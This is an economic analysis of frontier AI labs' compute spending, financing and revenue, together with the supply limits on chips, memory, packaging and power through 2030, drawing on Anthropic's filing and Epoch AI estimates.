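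Anthropic's signed commitments are too small to keep its compute spending growing at its recent rate. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, traces that spending back to $433 million in 2023. At fourfold growth, Anthropic would spend about $100 billion in the year to September 2027 and about $400 billion in the year after. The commitments cover roughly 70% of the first amount and less than a third of the second. Payments due differ slightly from costs in the accounts, but not by enough to explain the gap. To stay on trend, Anthropic would have to sign several hundred billion dollars of further commitments within about two years, and most of the spending would have to start soon after signing.

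OpenAI's budget is larger but has grown more slowly:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spending in 2026 | $18.8 billion from January to September | About $50 billion committed for the year |
| Recent yearly growth | Fourfold | Threefold |
| Future compute commitments | $900.9 billion (November) | $750 billion (September) |

The $50 billion figure for OpenAI comes from Epoch AI. The $750 billion figure comes from Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, and may use a different definition from Anthropic's filing. Anthropic is spending about $40 billion a year at its third-quarter rate, so OpenAI's spending lead has probably narrowed since the start of 2026.

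Labs are far less certain of their income than of their bills. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, customers had contractually committed to about $10.8 billion of future business. The company's own commitments are more than 80 times as large.

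Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring. Anthropic therefore plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the tenth percentile, so that it can still pay if demand is low. A lab that plans this way will sometimes order less capacity than lenders would finance, and then have to rent more at short notice when demand exceeds the forecast. The expensive contracts of the third quarter fit that pattern.

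### Is finance the limit?

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and outside lenders have since committed almost that much, some of them without Broadcom's guarantee. Labs now earn far more, so they can sign larger leases, and each loan that performs well should make the next one easier and cheaper to get.

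Anthropic's cash supports the conclusion for the near term. According to EconoTimes' *FT* (2026), it held $112.4 billion at the end of June 2026, about 1.6 times the commitments that fall due in the year to September 2027. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it had raised $141 billion from investors and spent very little of it. The share offering it proposed in November would add $58 billion to $64 billion, and a separate placement would add $26 billion. Since Anthropic still pays a premium for half of its computing despite having this much cash, it is probably short of chips and data centres rather than money.

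The evidence from the loans is less convincing. Epoch AI treats them as a test of whether investors will lend against revenue a lab has yet to earn, because companies arranged much of the finance early in 2026. But the TPU deal, 70% of the total, closed around June, and Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May. Negotiations may have started earlier, but most lenders had seen the jump in revenue before they committed.

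Investors also took on very little risk that depended on Anthropic alone. Only tranche B, 9% of the almost $50 billion, had no support from Broadcom or Google.

A larger deal, called Project North Star, offers a better test. 金融界's *黑石被曝投资Anthropic次级债90亿美元，票息10%* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, puts it at $60 billion for about 1.5 gigawatts of TPUs. The deal includes $18 billion of junior debt, which is repaid only after the senior debt, and Blackstone's funds have agreed to provide half of that. The junior debt pays 10%, compared with 8.5% on the comparable debt four months earlier, and fees and an initial discount raise the return further.

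Lenders are asking for a higher rate, contrary to Epoch AI's expectation that later deals would become cheaper. They are also providing four times as much junior debt, which has grown from 13% of the total to 30%. If the junior debt again has no supplier guarantee, investors are accepting much more direct exposure to Anthropic than before. Part of the higher rate was probably needed just to attract so many lenders at once. The deal is good evidence that money remains available at a cost Anthropic can afford.

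Blackstone had expected Anthropic to receive an investment-grade rating by the end of 2026. In late October, however, it told investors that Anthropic might start in the BB range, below investment grade, according to 钛媒体's *黑石集团预计Anthropic上市后或无法获得投资级评级，融资成本面临上升压力*. This is a lender's forecast, not a rating agency's decision. But a BB rating would exclude Anthropic from much of the largest pool of lenders unless a stronger company guaranteed its loans, because many insurers and pension funds hold mainly investment-grade debt.

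Guarantees may become scarce as the deals grow. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want their platform to finance more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs through 2028. At the TPU deal's cost per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would require up to $690 billion of debt. Guaranteeing the same 87% of that debt would take roughly $600 billion, about twenty times Broadcom's present limit. The full amount would never be outstanding at once, since each guarantee shrinks as the lab pays its lease. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, expects debt for AI chips to exceed $500 billion by 2028, according to 金融界's *黑石欲再筹360亿美元押注Anthropic!* (2026).

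Broadcom also lends to Anthropic directly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of Anthropic's promissory notes in place of cash rent for chips. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. At 9%, a note left unpaid for five years would grow by 56%. If the notes and the guarantee cover different chips, Broadcom could have as much as $71 billion at stake on a single customer.

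Google's position is similar. It sells computing to Anthropic, invests in it and backs the rent on its data centres. It can also make $30 billion of its funding conditional on Anthropic meeting revenue targets. The guarantees from Broadcom and Google protect lenders well if only Anthropic gets into trouble, for example by losing customers to OpenAI, because another lab could take over the chips. They offer less protection if demand for AI falls across the industry, because Broadcom and Google would lose sales just as lenders called on them to pay.

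A lack of money looks unlikely to hold back the training runs of 2027, since much of the funding is already committed. Growth at the same rate through 2028 would be harder to finance, because the labs would need either much larger guarantees from a few suppliers or enough income to borrow without guarantees.

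## Do larger training runs earn back their cost?

Investors will keep paying for larger training runs only if they expect the resulting models to earn the money back. A lab's total profit doesn't settle this, because a lab can make money overall and still lose money on its latest increase in training. A larger run is worth funding if

> extra revenue × gross margin > extra cost of the run + extra cost of experiments

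Extra revenue is what the lab earns before a better model replaces the current one, minus what it would have earned with a smaller run. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers.

### A tenfold larger run

Suppose a lab earns $17 billion a quarter, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. It can train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP for $1.6 billion or with 10²⁸ FLOP for $16 billion, a difference of $14.4 billion. Assume a gross margin of 60% and a model lifetime of six months. That lifetime is realistic, since models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026).

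The larger run must then bring in $14.4 billion ÷ 0.6 = $24 billion of extra revenue within six months. With the smaller run and level sales, the lab would earn $34 billion in that time, so the larger model has to raise revenue by 71%. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Assumption changed | Extra revenue needed | Rise over the smaller run |
|---|---|---|
| None | $24 billion | 71% |
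| Gross margin of 44% | $33 billion | 96% |
| Gross margin of 80% | $18 billion | 53% |
| Model lifetime of 12 months | $24 billion | 35% |
| Extra experiments that cost as much as the extra training | $48 billion | 141% |
| Revenue of $34 billion a quarter | $24 billion | 35% |
| Revenue of $1.4 billion a quarter | $24 billion | 857% |
| A run twice as large instead of ten times | $2.7 billion | 8% |

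Anthropic earned $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and the larger run would have had to increase that revenue almost tenfold to earn back its cost. A year later, a much smaller percentage increase would have been enough. Growing revenue can therefore justify larger runs even if they improve models no more than before.

The example is generous in one respect, because a model trained on ten times the compute has about three times as many active parameters and so costs about three times as much per token to serve. The lab would have to charge three times as much per token to keep its margin. But a lab can train the same base model further and release it again under a new name, so a run can bring in revenue for longer than six months.

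### Revenue to late 2026

The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) grew from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). You and Bye note that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year.

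Anthropic's and OpenAI's profits look very different. The table combines figures from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026), and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The adjusted results leave out share-based pay and, for Anthropic, charitable contributions.

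| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Anthropic, adjusted operating result | $2.2 billion profit | $2.5 billion profit |
| OpenAI, revenue | $6.7 billion | $10.0 billion |
| OpenAI, adjusted operating result | $10.1 billion loss | $10.9 billion loss |

Without the adjustments, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It mainly blamed expensive short-term computing. A $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations also contributed, and without it Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. OpenAI's adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report. OpenAI's revenue rose by $3.3 billion between the two quarters,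 and its adjusted costs rose by $4.1 billion.

Anthropic's quarterly growth fell sharply, from 144% to 47%, but 47% a quarter still compounds to 4.7-fold a year. OpenAI grew slightly faster. Competition is a more obvious cause of the slowdown than saturated demand. OpenAI cut its prices aggressively, while Anthropic's own price reductions and discounts lowered its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) suggests that demand for Anthropic's products may be nearing saturation, but one weaker quarter after an exceptional one is thin evidence for that.

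The companies' revenues are not strictly comparable because, when customers buy a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price and OpenAI counts only its share. Annualised figures can also mislead. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that the annualised figure of $50 billion OpenAI gave in October was $20 billion below what it had told investors a month earlier.

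### Serving customers and training models

Labs can earn a good return on serving customers and still lose money because of training. In 2025, Anthropic had $4.5 billion of revenue and spent $2.7 billion on computing to serve customers, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of press reports. The remaining $1.8 billion covered 44% of its spending on research compute. At MiniMax and Z.ai, the revenue left after serving costs covered only about a tenth of that spending.

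Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing reported that less than a third of the computing bill went to serving customers, which puts that portion at $3 billion at most. Subtracting it from revenue leaves over $13 billion, or about 80% of revenue.

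Before Anthropic made its filing public, PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, estimated a gross margin of 44% for the second quarter. The 80% figure leaves out costs other than computing, such as the share that cloud platforms keep, so the true margin is probably lower. The 60% in the example above is between 44% and 80%.

Labs pay for training before they earn anything from it, so a fair comparison sets revenue against earlier spending. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, which paid for much of what it sold in the first half of 2026. In those six months, it had $13 billion left after the cost of serving customers, more than three times what it had spent on that compute. Staff and other costs added $2.9 billion to the 2025 spending, and the $13 billion was still almost twice the total. The true return was somewhat lower, because Anthropic trained some of the models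 it sold in those months in 2026, and the 2025 figures leave out that spending.

This delay also means a growing lab can report losses even if every model earns back its training cost. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion on training in one year and earns $20 billion from the resulting model in the next, after serving costs. If it spends $40 billion on training that second year, it reports a loss of $20 billion.

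OpenAI's losses might have this cause, but its figures don't show whether they do. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts its 2025 revenue at $13.1 billion and its costs at $34 billion. The cost total does not separate training from serving, and OpenAI also serves many people who pay nothing.

Anthropic's high return is an average over all its research, including the cheap improvements it would have made anyway, so the last billion dollars it spent may have earned much less. The added cost of a larger run is the high price of chips rented at short notice, because Anthropic could rent fewer of them if the run were smaller.

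### Why better models might be worth far more

Revenue has sometimes jumped when models became good enough for a new kind of work. OpenAI earned $28 million in 2022 and was earning at an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023, after it released ChatGPT and GPT-4. You and Bye suggest that coding agents, programs that write and test software largely on their own, passed a similar threshold with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, a much larger rise than the 71% in the example.

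If more such thresholds lie ahead, a larger run could pay for itself even though most runs bring modest improvements. You and Bye mention larger projects and office work outside programming as possible next steps. But the jumps so far are evidence that better models pay off, not specifically that larger runs do. ChatGPT was a new product as well as a better model, and much of the progress in coding came from post-training.

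### The GATE model

GATE, a model of the world economy that Epoch AI published in 2025, makes a broader case for spending more. Its name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, and it links AI investment to economic growth in a loop:

1. Each year, society divides its output between consumption and investment. Investment pays for ordinary capital, AI chips, and research into better hardware and algorithms.
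2. More chips and better algorithms increase effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it.
3. Training with more effective compute raises the share of work tasks that AI can do.
4. The chips that run trained models then act as extra workers on those tasks, and people move to the tasks that remain.
5. Output rises, which leaves more to invest the next year.

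GATE then calculates the investment path that maximizes the value of people's consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption. Under its default settings, that path included trillions of dollars of AI investment in 2025, many times what companies were spending.

A simplified calculation with the same ingredients shows why the answer is so large. Let f be the share of tasks that AI can do, and assume that computing power to do them is plentiful. Every task matters equally, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, which means that extra output from one task makes up poorly for a shortage of another. The effective amount of labour is then multiplied by

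> 1 ÷ (1 − f)²

People concentrating on fewer tasks accounts for one factor of 1 ÷ (1 − f), and the abundance of everything AI does accounts for the other. If labour contributes two-thirds of output and the amount of other capital stays fixed, output rises as follows:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Effective labour | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2× | 1.15× |
| 50% | 4× | 2.5× |
| 90% | 100× | 22× |

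In a world economy of about $100 trillion, automating 10% of tasks would add $15 trillion a year. Reaching that point a year earlier would be worth about 19 times the roughly $800 billion that the five hyperscalers are investing in 2026. Even a one-in-ten chance of doing so would be worth $1.5 trillion.

The result depends most on the link between training compute and automation. If AI needs far more compute than GATE assumes to learn most jobs, or if the main obstacle is something else, such as a lack of suitable training data, investing heavily now brings little return. Bottlenecks also matter, since automating 10% of tasks raises output by 7% instead of 15% if tasks cannot substitute for one another at all.

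In GATE's basic version, investors also know in advance what automation will bring. Real investors don't, and they could lose everything if they are wrong. The model includes costs of expanding too quickly, which limit early investment, so assuming higher costs would spread the spending over more years.

The main problem with applying GATE to a lab is that it counts benefits to everyone, while a lab gets only what its customers pay. Competition also passes much of the gain on to customers in lower prices. If labs received 5% of the $15 trillion, they would earn $750 billion a year, but GATE's result depends on the full amount. GATE is a good argument that society could gain from more investment, but it is much less informative about whether investors in one company would.

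### Threats to the return

Larger runs improve models less and less per dollar. Ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss by only about a third, and OpenAI moved money from pre-training to post-training for GPT-5 because it expected a better return there. Defenders of larger runs reply that customers pay for finished work, not for lower loss. A model that completes a task 95% of the time instead of 80% leaves its users a quarter as many failures to fix, which can be worth far more than the change in loss suggests. This is a good reason to expect some large runs to earn back their cost, but investors can't use it to predict which ones will.

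Rivals can also copy part of the result cheaply through distillation, which means training their own models on a better model's answers. If each of the 13 million exchanges that MiniMax allegedly extracted from Claude had 2,000 generated tokens at $25 per million, MiniMax could have bought them all for about $650,000. Anthropic spent more than 6,000 times as much on research compute in 2025. Rivals can also learn which methods work from publications and rumours, and Denain and Wu point out that just knowing something is possible helps them choose what to try.

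So far, copying has not taken much revenue from the leaders. In late 2025 and 2026, every other company devoted to developing models had annualised revenue below $1 billion, according to You and Bye. MiniMax spent several times as much on research compute as it earned from customers after the cost of serving them, so copying did not make it profitable. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models so new that rivals have had little time to copy them. Copying is more likely to shorten a model's profitable life and push down the price of older models. The example shows how much a shorter life would matter.

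Better algorithms and chips also reduce the cost of matching a training run, even if nobody copies the model. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.49-fold, the cost of matching a $16 billion run falls to $7.6 billion after six months, $3.6 billion after a year and $0.8 billion after two. The lab that did the original run can use the new methods too, and it starts its next run with the customers and income it gained from the last one. But the model itself stops being a valuable asset within a year or two, so most of the profit has to come early.

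Chips lose value for a similar reason. If price-performance keeps improving at the same rate, a lab three years into a five-year lease at a fixed price will be paying about 3.3 times as much for each operation as a rival buying new chips. Older chips can still hold their value while demand exceeds supply. H100 rents rose in 2026 despite the arrival of much better chips, and labs can serve customers with chips that are no longer suitable for the largest runs. If demand falls, old chips lose value just as labs' revenue falls, and labs still have to pay for their leases.

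Short model lifetimes seem the most serious of these threats, because they affect even a successful run. A tenfold increase could still pay off, but only if the lab already has enough customers to earn the money back quickly.

### How much revenue would justify the capex?

Goldman Sachs estimates that the five hyperscalers need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even on their spending, but that users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications for the companies to earn strong returns. Both figures come from البيان's *1.2 تريليون دولار إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي في 2027* (2026), an Arabic news report. Goldman expects the five companies' capex to rise from $800 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027 and $1.4 trillion in 2028.

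The two figures differ partly because breaking even is a lower standard than a strong return. They also measure spending at different points. Users pay application companies, which pay labs, which pay hyperscalers, and each company keeps part of the money. Suppose application companies pay half their revenue to labs, and labs spend 58% of theirs on computing, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. For hyperscalers to receive $300 billion, users would have to spend about $1 trillion. The true shares vary, and many users pay labs directly, but the example shows that the two figures can be consistent.

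The number of years of spending included also changes the answer. By Epoch AI's estimate, a data centre that costs $38 billion up front costs about $8.5 billion a year over its life. At that ratio:

| Capex to recover | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| 2027 only, $1.2 trillion | $270 billion |
| 2027 only, with servers that last three years | $410 billion |
| 2026 to 2028, $3.4 trillion | $760 billion |

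The $300 billion figure appears to cover about one year of spending at the 2027 level. If the companies do all the capital spending Goldman expects, they will probably need considerably more. But some of the data centres will serve ordinary cloud customers, so AI revenue doesn't have to cover the whole amount.

PitchBook calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030, with a gross margin of 40–50%, to justify a valuation of $965 billion. With a margin below 35%, the company would be worth 70–81% less. Reaching that revenue from $17 billion a quarter would require growth of 50–60% a year for four years, which is far slower than Anthropic's recent growth but extremely fast for a company of its size. Williams also concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but to recover what it has promised to spend on computing.

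Users currently spend much less than $1 trillion a year. You and Bye cite an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in August 2026, after removing double counting. If spending tripled each year, it would pass $1 trillion in early 2028. If it grew 50% a year, getting there would take four years, by which time the hyperscalers would have replaced many of the servers they bought in 2026.

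### Why competition can push spending too high

A run can be worth its cost to one lab even if it adds nothing to the profits of the industry. Suppose two labs each earn $34 billion over a model's six-month life, at a gross margin of 60%. Each can do the $1.6 billion run or one twice as large for $3.2 billion. If only one does the larger run, a tenth of the other's customers switch to it, taking $3.4 billion of revenue with them. Total revenue stays the same. The profits, after paying for the run, are:

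| | Lab B does the smaller run | Lab B does the larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A does the smaller run | A: $18.8 billion, B: $18.8 billion | A: $16.8 billion, B: $19.2 billion |
| Lab A does the larger run | A: $19.2 billion, B: $16.8 billion | A: $17.2 billion, B: $17.2 billion |

Lab A and Lab B each earn $0.4 billion more by choosing the larger run, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose it, and each ends up $1.6 billion worse off than if both had chosen the smaller one. They would gain by agreeing to spend less, but each would then be tempted to break the agreement.

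The pressure to spend more weakens as runs become more expensive. Doubling the budget again, from $3.2 billion to $6.4 billion, pays off only if more than 16% of revenue is at stake, and the next doubling pays off only if more than 31% is. Labs stop increasing their budgets when another increase would cost more than the revenue from the customers they might win or lose.

Labs seem to spend partly out of fear of falling behind. As Mowshowitz reads its filing, Anthropic claims that its business will lose to rivals unless its models learn to speed up its AI research. Customers also move between labs. OpenAI's business sales doubled in the quarter when Anthropic's growth slowed. But both companies' revenue rose strongly, so they were not just taking customers from each other.

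When better models attract new customers to AI, some of the extra spending benefits all the competing labs. Customers also gain from better models and lower prices, so spending that is too high for the labs' shareholders may still be good for society. Copying lowers budgets, because a lab that expects rivals to share the benefits of its research has less reason to pay for it. But the risk of losing customers within months probably influences the few leading labs more, and could lead them to fund larger runs than their combined profits would justify.

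## Does more spending buy more computing power, or only higher prices?

More spending has bought more computing power and also raised prices. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, faster than capital spending grew over most of that time. But in 2026 buyers paid more for memory and chip rentals than they had a year earlier. The faster factories and power connections can expand, the more of any further spending will go to additional computing power rather than higher prices.

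Economists measure this with the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the quantity sold rises when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant ε and buyers together multiply their spending by s, then

> quantity grows by a factor of s^(ε/(1+ε))
>
> price grows by a factor of s^(1/(1+ε))

Doubling total spending would have these effects:

| Elasticity | Quantity | Price |
|---|---|---|
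| 0 | 1.00× | 2.00× |
| 0.25 | 1.15× | 1.74× |
| 1 | 1.41× | 1.41× |
| 4 | 1.74× | 1.15× |

The elasticities are only illustrations. Just after a surge in demand, the actual elasticity of supply is probably close to those in the top rows, because nobody can build a chip factory in a few months. Several years later, it should be closer to the one in the bottom row.

A single lab can expand much more easily than the whole industry because it can outbid other users for existing chips. Anthropic, for example, gained computing power through a deal with SpaceX that added no chips to the world's supply. The deal covers all of the Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

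OpenAI and Anthropic can't keep increasing their computing power faster than the world total for long. Epoch AI estimates that they used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples each year while the total grows 2.5-fold, a 20% share becomes 82% in three years. In Epoch AI's own example, the total triples each year, as it did in 2025, and their share takes five years to reach about 80%. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will slow towards that rate, which makes the faster timetable more likely.

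### Higher prices in 2026

In October 2026, TrendForce raised its forecast of 2027 growth in capital spending by the nine largest cloud providers from 50% to 60%. Ten percentage points of growth on its 2026 total is about $96 billion. 金融界's *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes the change to higher expected server prices, component shortages that had pushed up quotes, and some suppliers' requests for payment in advance. None of these reasons implies that the companies will buy more chips. The first two are about higher prices, while prepayment only makes buyers pay sooner.

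Rents are the clearest evidence of rising prices because they show how the price of the same product changes over time. An H100 on a one-year contract cost almost 40% more to rent in March 2026 than in October 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that GPU rental prices rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. According to SemiAnalysis, customers could hardly find chips to rent without a long contract because those who already had chips would not give them up. The extra rent went to the owners of existing chips, so its immediate effect was to move money between companies.

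The price of ordinary computer memory rose even more. The blogger Martin Alderson shows one type, DDR5, going from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. AI chips use a different type, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but manufacturers make both from the same supply of silicon wafers, so making more HBM leaves less capacity for DDR5.

Epoch AI estimates that HBM has also become a larger share of an AI chip's component costs, rising from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Somala (2026), in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, estimates that the four largest US chip designers spent $12 billion on HBM in 2024 and $32 billion in 2025. Their spending on all other components roughly doubled, from $10 billion to $20 billion. But this is weak evidence of higher HBM prices, because newer chips carry more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much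 as the H200.

Labs also rationed computing power, so prices alone understate the shortage. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages because its server capacity had not kept up with demand. According to Alderson, Anthropic also reduced how much work its Opus 4.6 model did by default and temporarily removed some older models from its coding tool. Flat subscriptions make rationing more likely. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* points out that a customer who uses AI ten times as much costs the provider about ten times as much but pays the same monthly fee.

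### What capex and chip sales can show

If prices were absorbing most of the extra money, computing power should grow more slowly than spending. The available growth rates are:

| Measure | Yearly growth |
|---|---|
| Capex of the five hyperscalers, 2023 to early 2026 | 1.7-fold |
| Capex of TrendForce's nine companies, 2026 | 2.06-fold |
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |
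| Chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49-fold |

Computing power grew 2.5-fold a year while capex grew 1.7-fold, so computing power per dollar of capex rose 1.47-fold a year. That is almost exactly the measured improvement in chips, so these figures show no sign that higher prices were offsetting better technology before 2026.

The comparison looks worse for 2026. With capex growing 2.06-fold and chips improving at the usual rate, computing power should grow about 3.1-fold. If it grows only 2.5-fold, a dollar of capex buys about 19% less computing power than expected.

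That 19% does not measure a price rise, because capex includes land, buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers, while the chip figures cover only AI chips, including those bought by companies outside TrendForce's nine. Companies also pay for some things long before the chips arrive, so a rush to start new data centres would raise capex this year and computing power only later.

The 2.5-fold rate is an average over more than two years, and recent growth may be slower. Epoch AI finds some signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a pause between chip generations. Nvidia recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

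The figure for performance per dollar could also miss the effect of a shortage on prices. An earlier version of Epoch AI's chip sales data gives the H100 the same price, $25,000, in every quarter from late 2022 to the end of 2024. Data like these capture the gain when buyers move to a better chip, but not any rise in the price of the old one. The growth rates are therefore good evidence that spending has bought much more computing power, but they don't reliably show how much more it would have bought without shortages.

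### Chip manufacturing and packaging

An AI chip combines logic, which does the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of this logic on silicon wafers, then places logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. This form of advanced packaging is called CoWoS. Logic, packaging and HBM have all been in short supply since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

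Packaging was the worst bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four US designers bought nearly all of TSMC's capacity. TSMC had planned to expand from about 15,000 wafers a month in December 2023 to about 34,000 a month in December 2024, and it kept expanding in 2025. The shortage had eased by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). So packaging supply can respond to demand within about two years, though new plants need specialised equipment and trained staff.

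Logic chips are different because the four designers used only about 11% of the world's most advanced wafer capacity in 2024 and 2025, while most of the rest went into phones, PCs and other products. AI companies could therefore get more wafers by outbidding other buyers, without waiting for new factories. Apple did something similar in 2023, when it took about 90% of TSMC's newest production.

Outbidding other buyers will help less as AI's share grows. Nvidia is moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre process with Rubin, and Epoch AI expects advanced wafers to become a more serious limit over the next few years. More wafers will then require new factories. In a February 2026 statement collected by the investor Tom Tunguz, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said there would be no relief until 2028.

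Even when companies invest in wafer factories over many years, capacity grows more slowly than spending. From 2014 to 2023, TSMC's capital spending grew 15% a year, while its wafer capacity grew 8% a year. Based on that record, Epoch AI estimated that if spending grew 50% a year, capacity would grow 27% a year.

### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the main bottleneck in 2025. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large quantities, and by May 2026 all three had effectively sold out. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

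Memory makers first increased the supply of HBM by converting capacity from ordinary memory. That helped HBM output grow two- to threefold in 2024 but also made ordinary memory scarcer. US export controls freed some more supply by closing off the Chinese market. Samsung alone shipped about 7 million HBM stacks to China in December 2024. Neither source of extra supply can grow for long, so further growth depends on new production lines.

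Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new memory production lines at SK Hynix, including the machines that print circuits on the wafers. A memory maker that builds a factory risks finishing it just as demand falls. A customer who pays in advance takes on part of that risk, which makes it safer for the maker to build more. But a new line takes time to build, and until it opens, the customer's money mostly affects who gets the existing supply.

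### Power and buildings

The time needed to add power varies enormously from one step to another. Epoch AI gave these figures for the United States in 2024:

| Step | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Gas or solar plant | Under 2 years |
| Large electrical transformer | Up to 2 years |
| Recent power stations above 3 gigawatts | About 5 years |
| Connecting a new plant to the grid | About 5 years |
| Long-distance transmission line | About 10 years |

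A developer can avoid the longest waits by generating power on site, and the cost would rarely deter it. At the prices Epoch AI used, a gas plant without carbon capture costs about $900 per kilowatt, while enough H100s to use that power cost about $17,000. Paying three times the usual price for the plant would raise their combined cost by only about 10%. AI companies can therefore outbid almost any other buyer of turbines, which helps explain why SemiAnalysis lists gas turbines among the products whose prices have jumped. The lead time for gas plants may well be longer now than in 2024.

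Money does less to shorten the wait for permits and grid connections. Epoch AI points out that a site with a large power connection, permits and equipment is worth much more than an empty field, and that only some companies control such sites. Anthropic and Fluidstack are using five of these sites at once instead of waiting for one developer to prepare everything. Renting from many owners shortens a company's wait, but the supply of prepared sites is limited.

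The data centre itself takes about two years to build. Epoch AI's average for a gigawatt site is 2.1 years, and the largest have gone from empty land to operation in less than two, according to its *AI data centers*. Chips can't be used until the building is finished. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in October 2025 that the company could end up with chips in storage because it had no powered buildings ready for them.

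A two-year wait is a serious problem when demand grows this fast. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a site ordered today should be designed for runs about 29 times as large as today's (5^2.1, for a wait of 2.1 years). Builders who guess too low cannot correct the mistake for another two years, and the shortage raises rents in the meantime.

Single sites have nonetheless grown quickly. Since 2024, the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Computing capacity has grown faster because newer chips do more computation with the same power. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about 2.5 times the capacity of Colossus 2 today. Unless another site overtakes Hyperion, the computing record would then be doubling only about every 11 months.

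### The 2024 forecast for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) remains the most detailed analysis of how these limits combine. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is about as large as the state-funded run that Berg and Ho described for 2027. The forecast did not address whether companies would pay for a suitable cluster, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

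| Limit | Supply available by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first, followed by chips. It estimated the power that the run would need by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, which used 27 megawatts:

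> 27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 gigawatts

The run would be 5,000 times as large, but chips would be four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double their speed, and the run would last three times as long.

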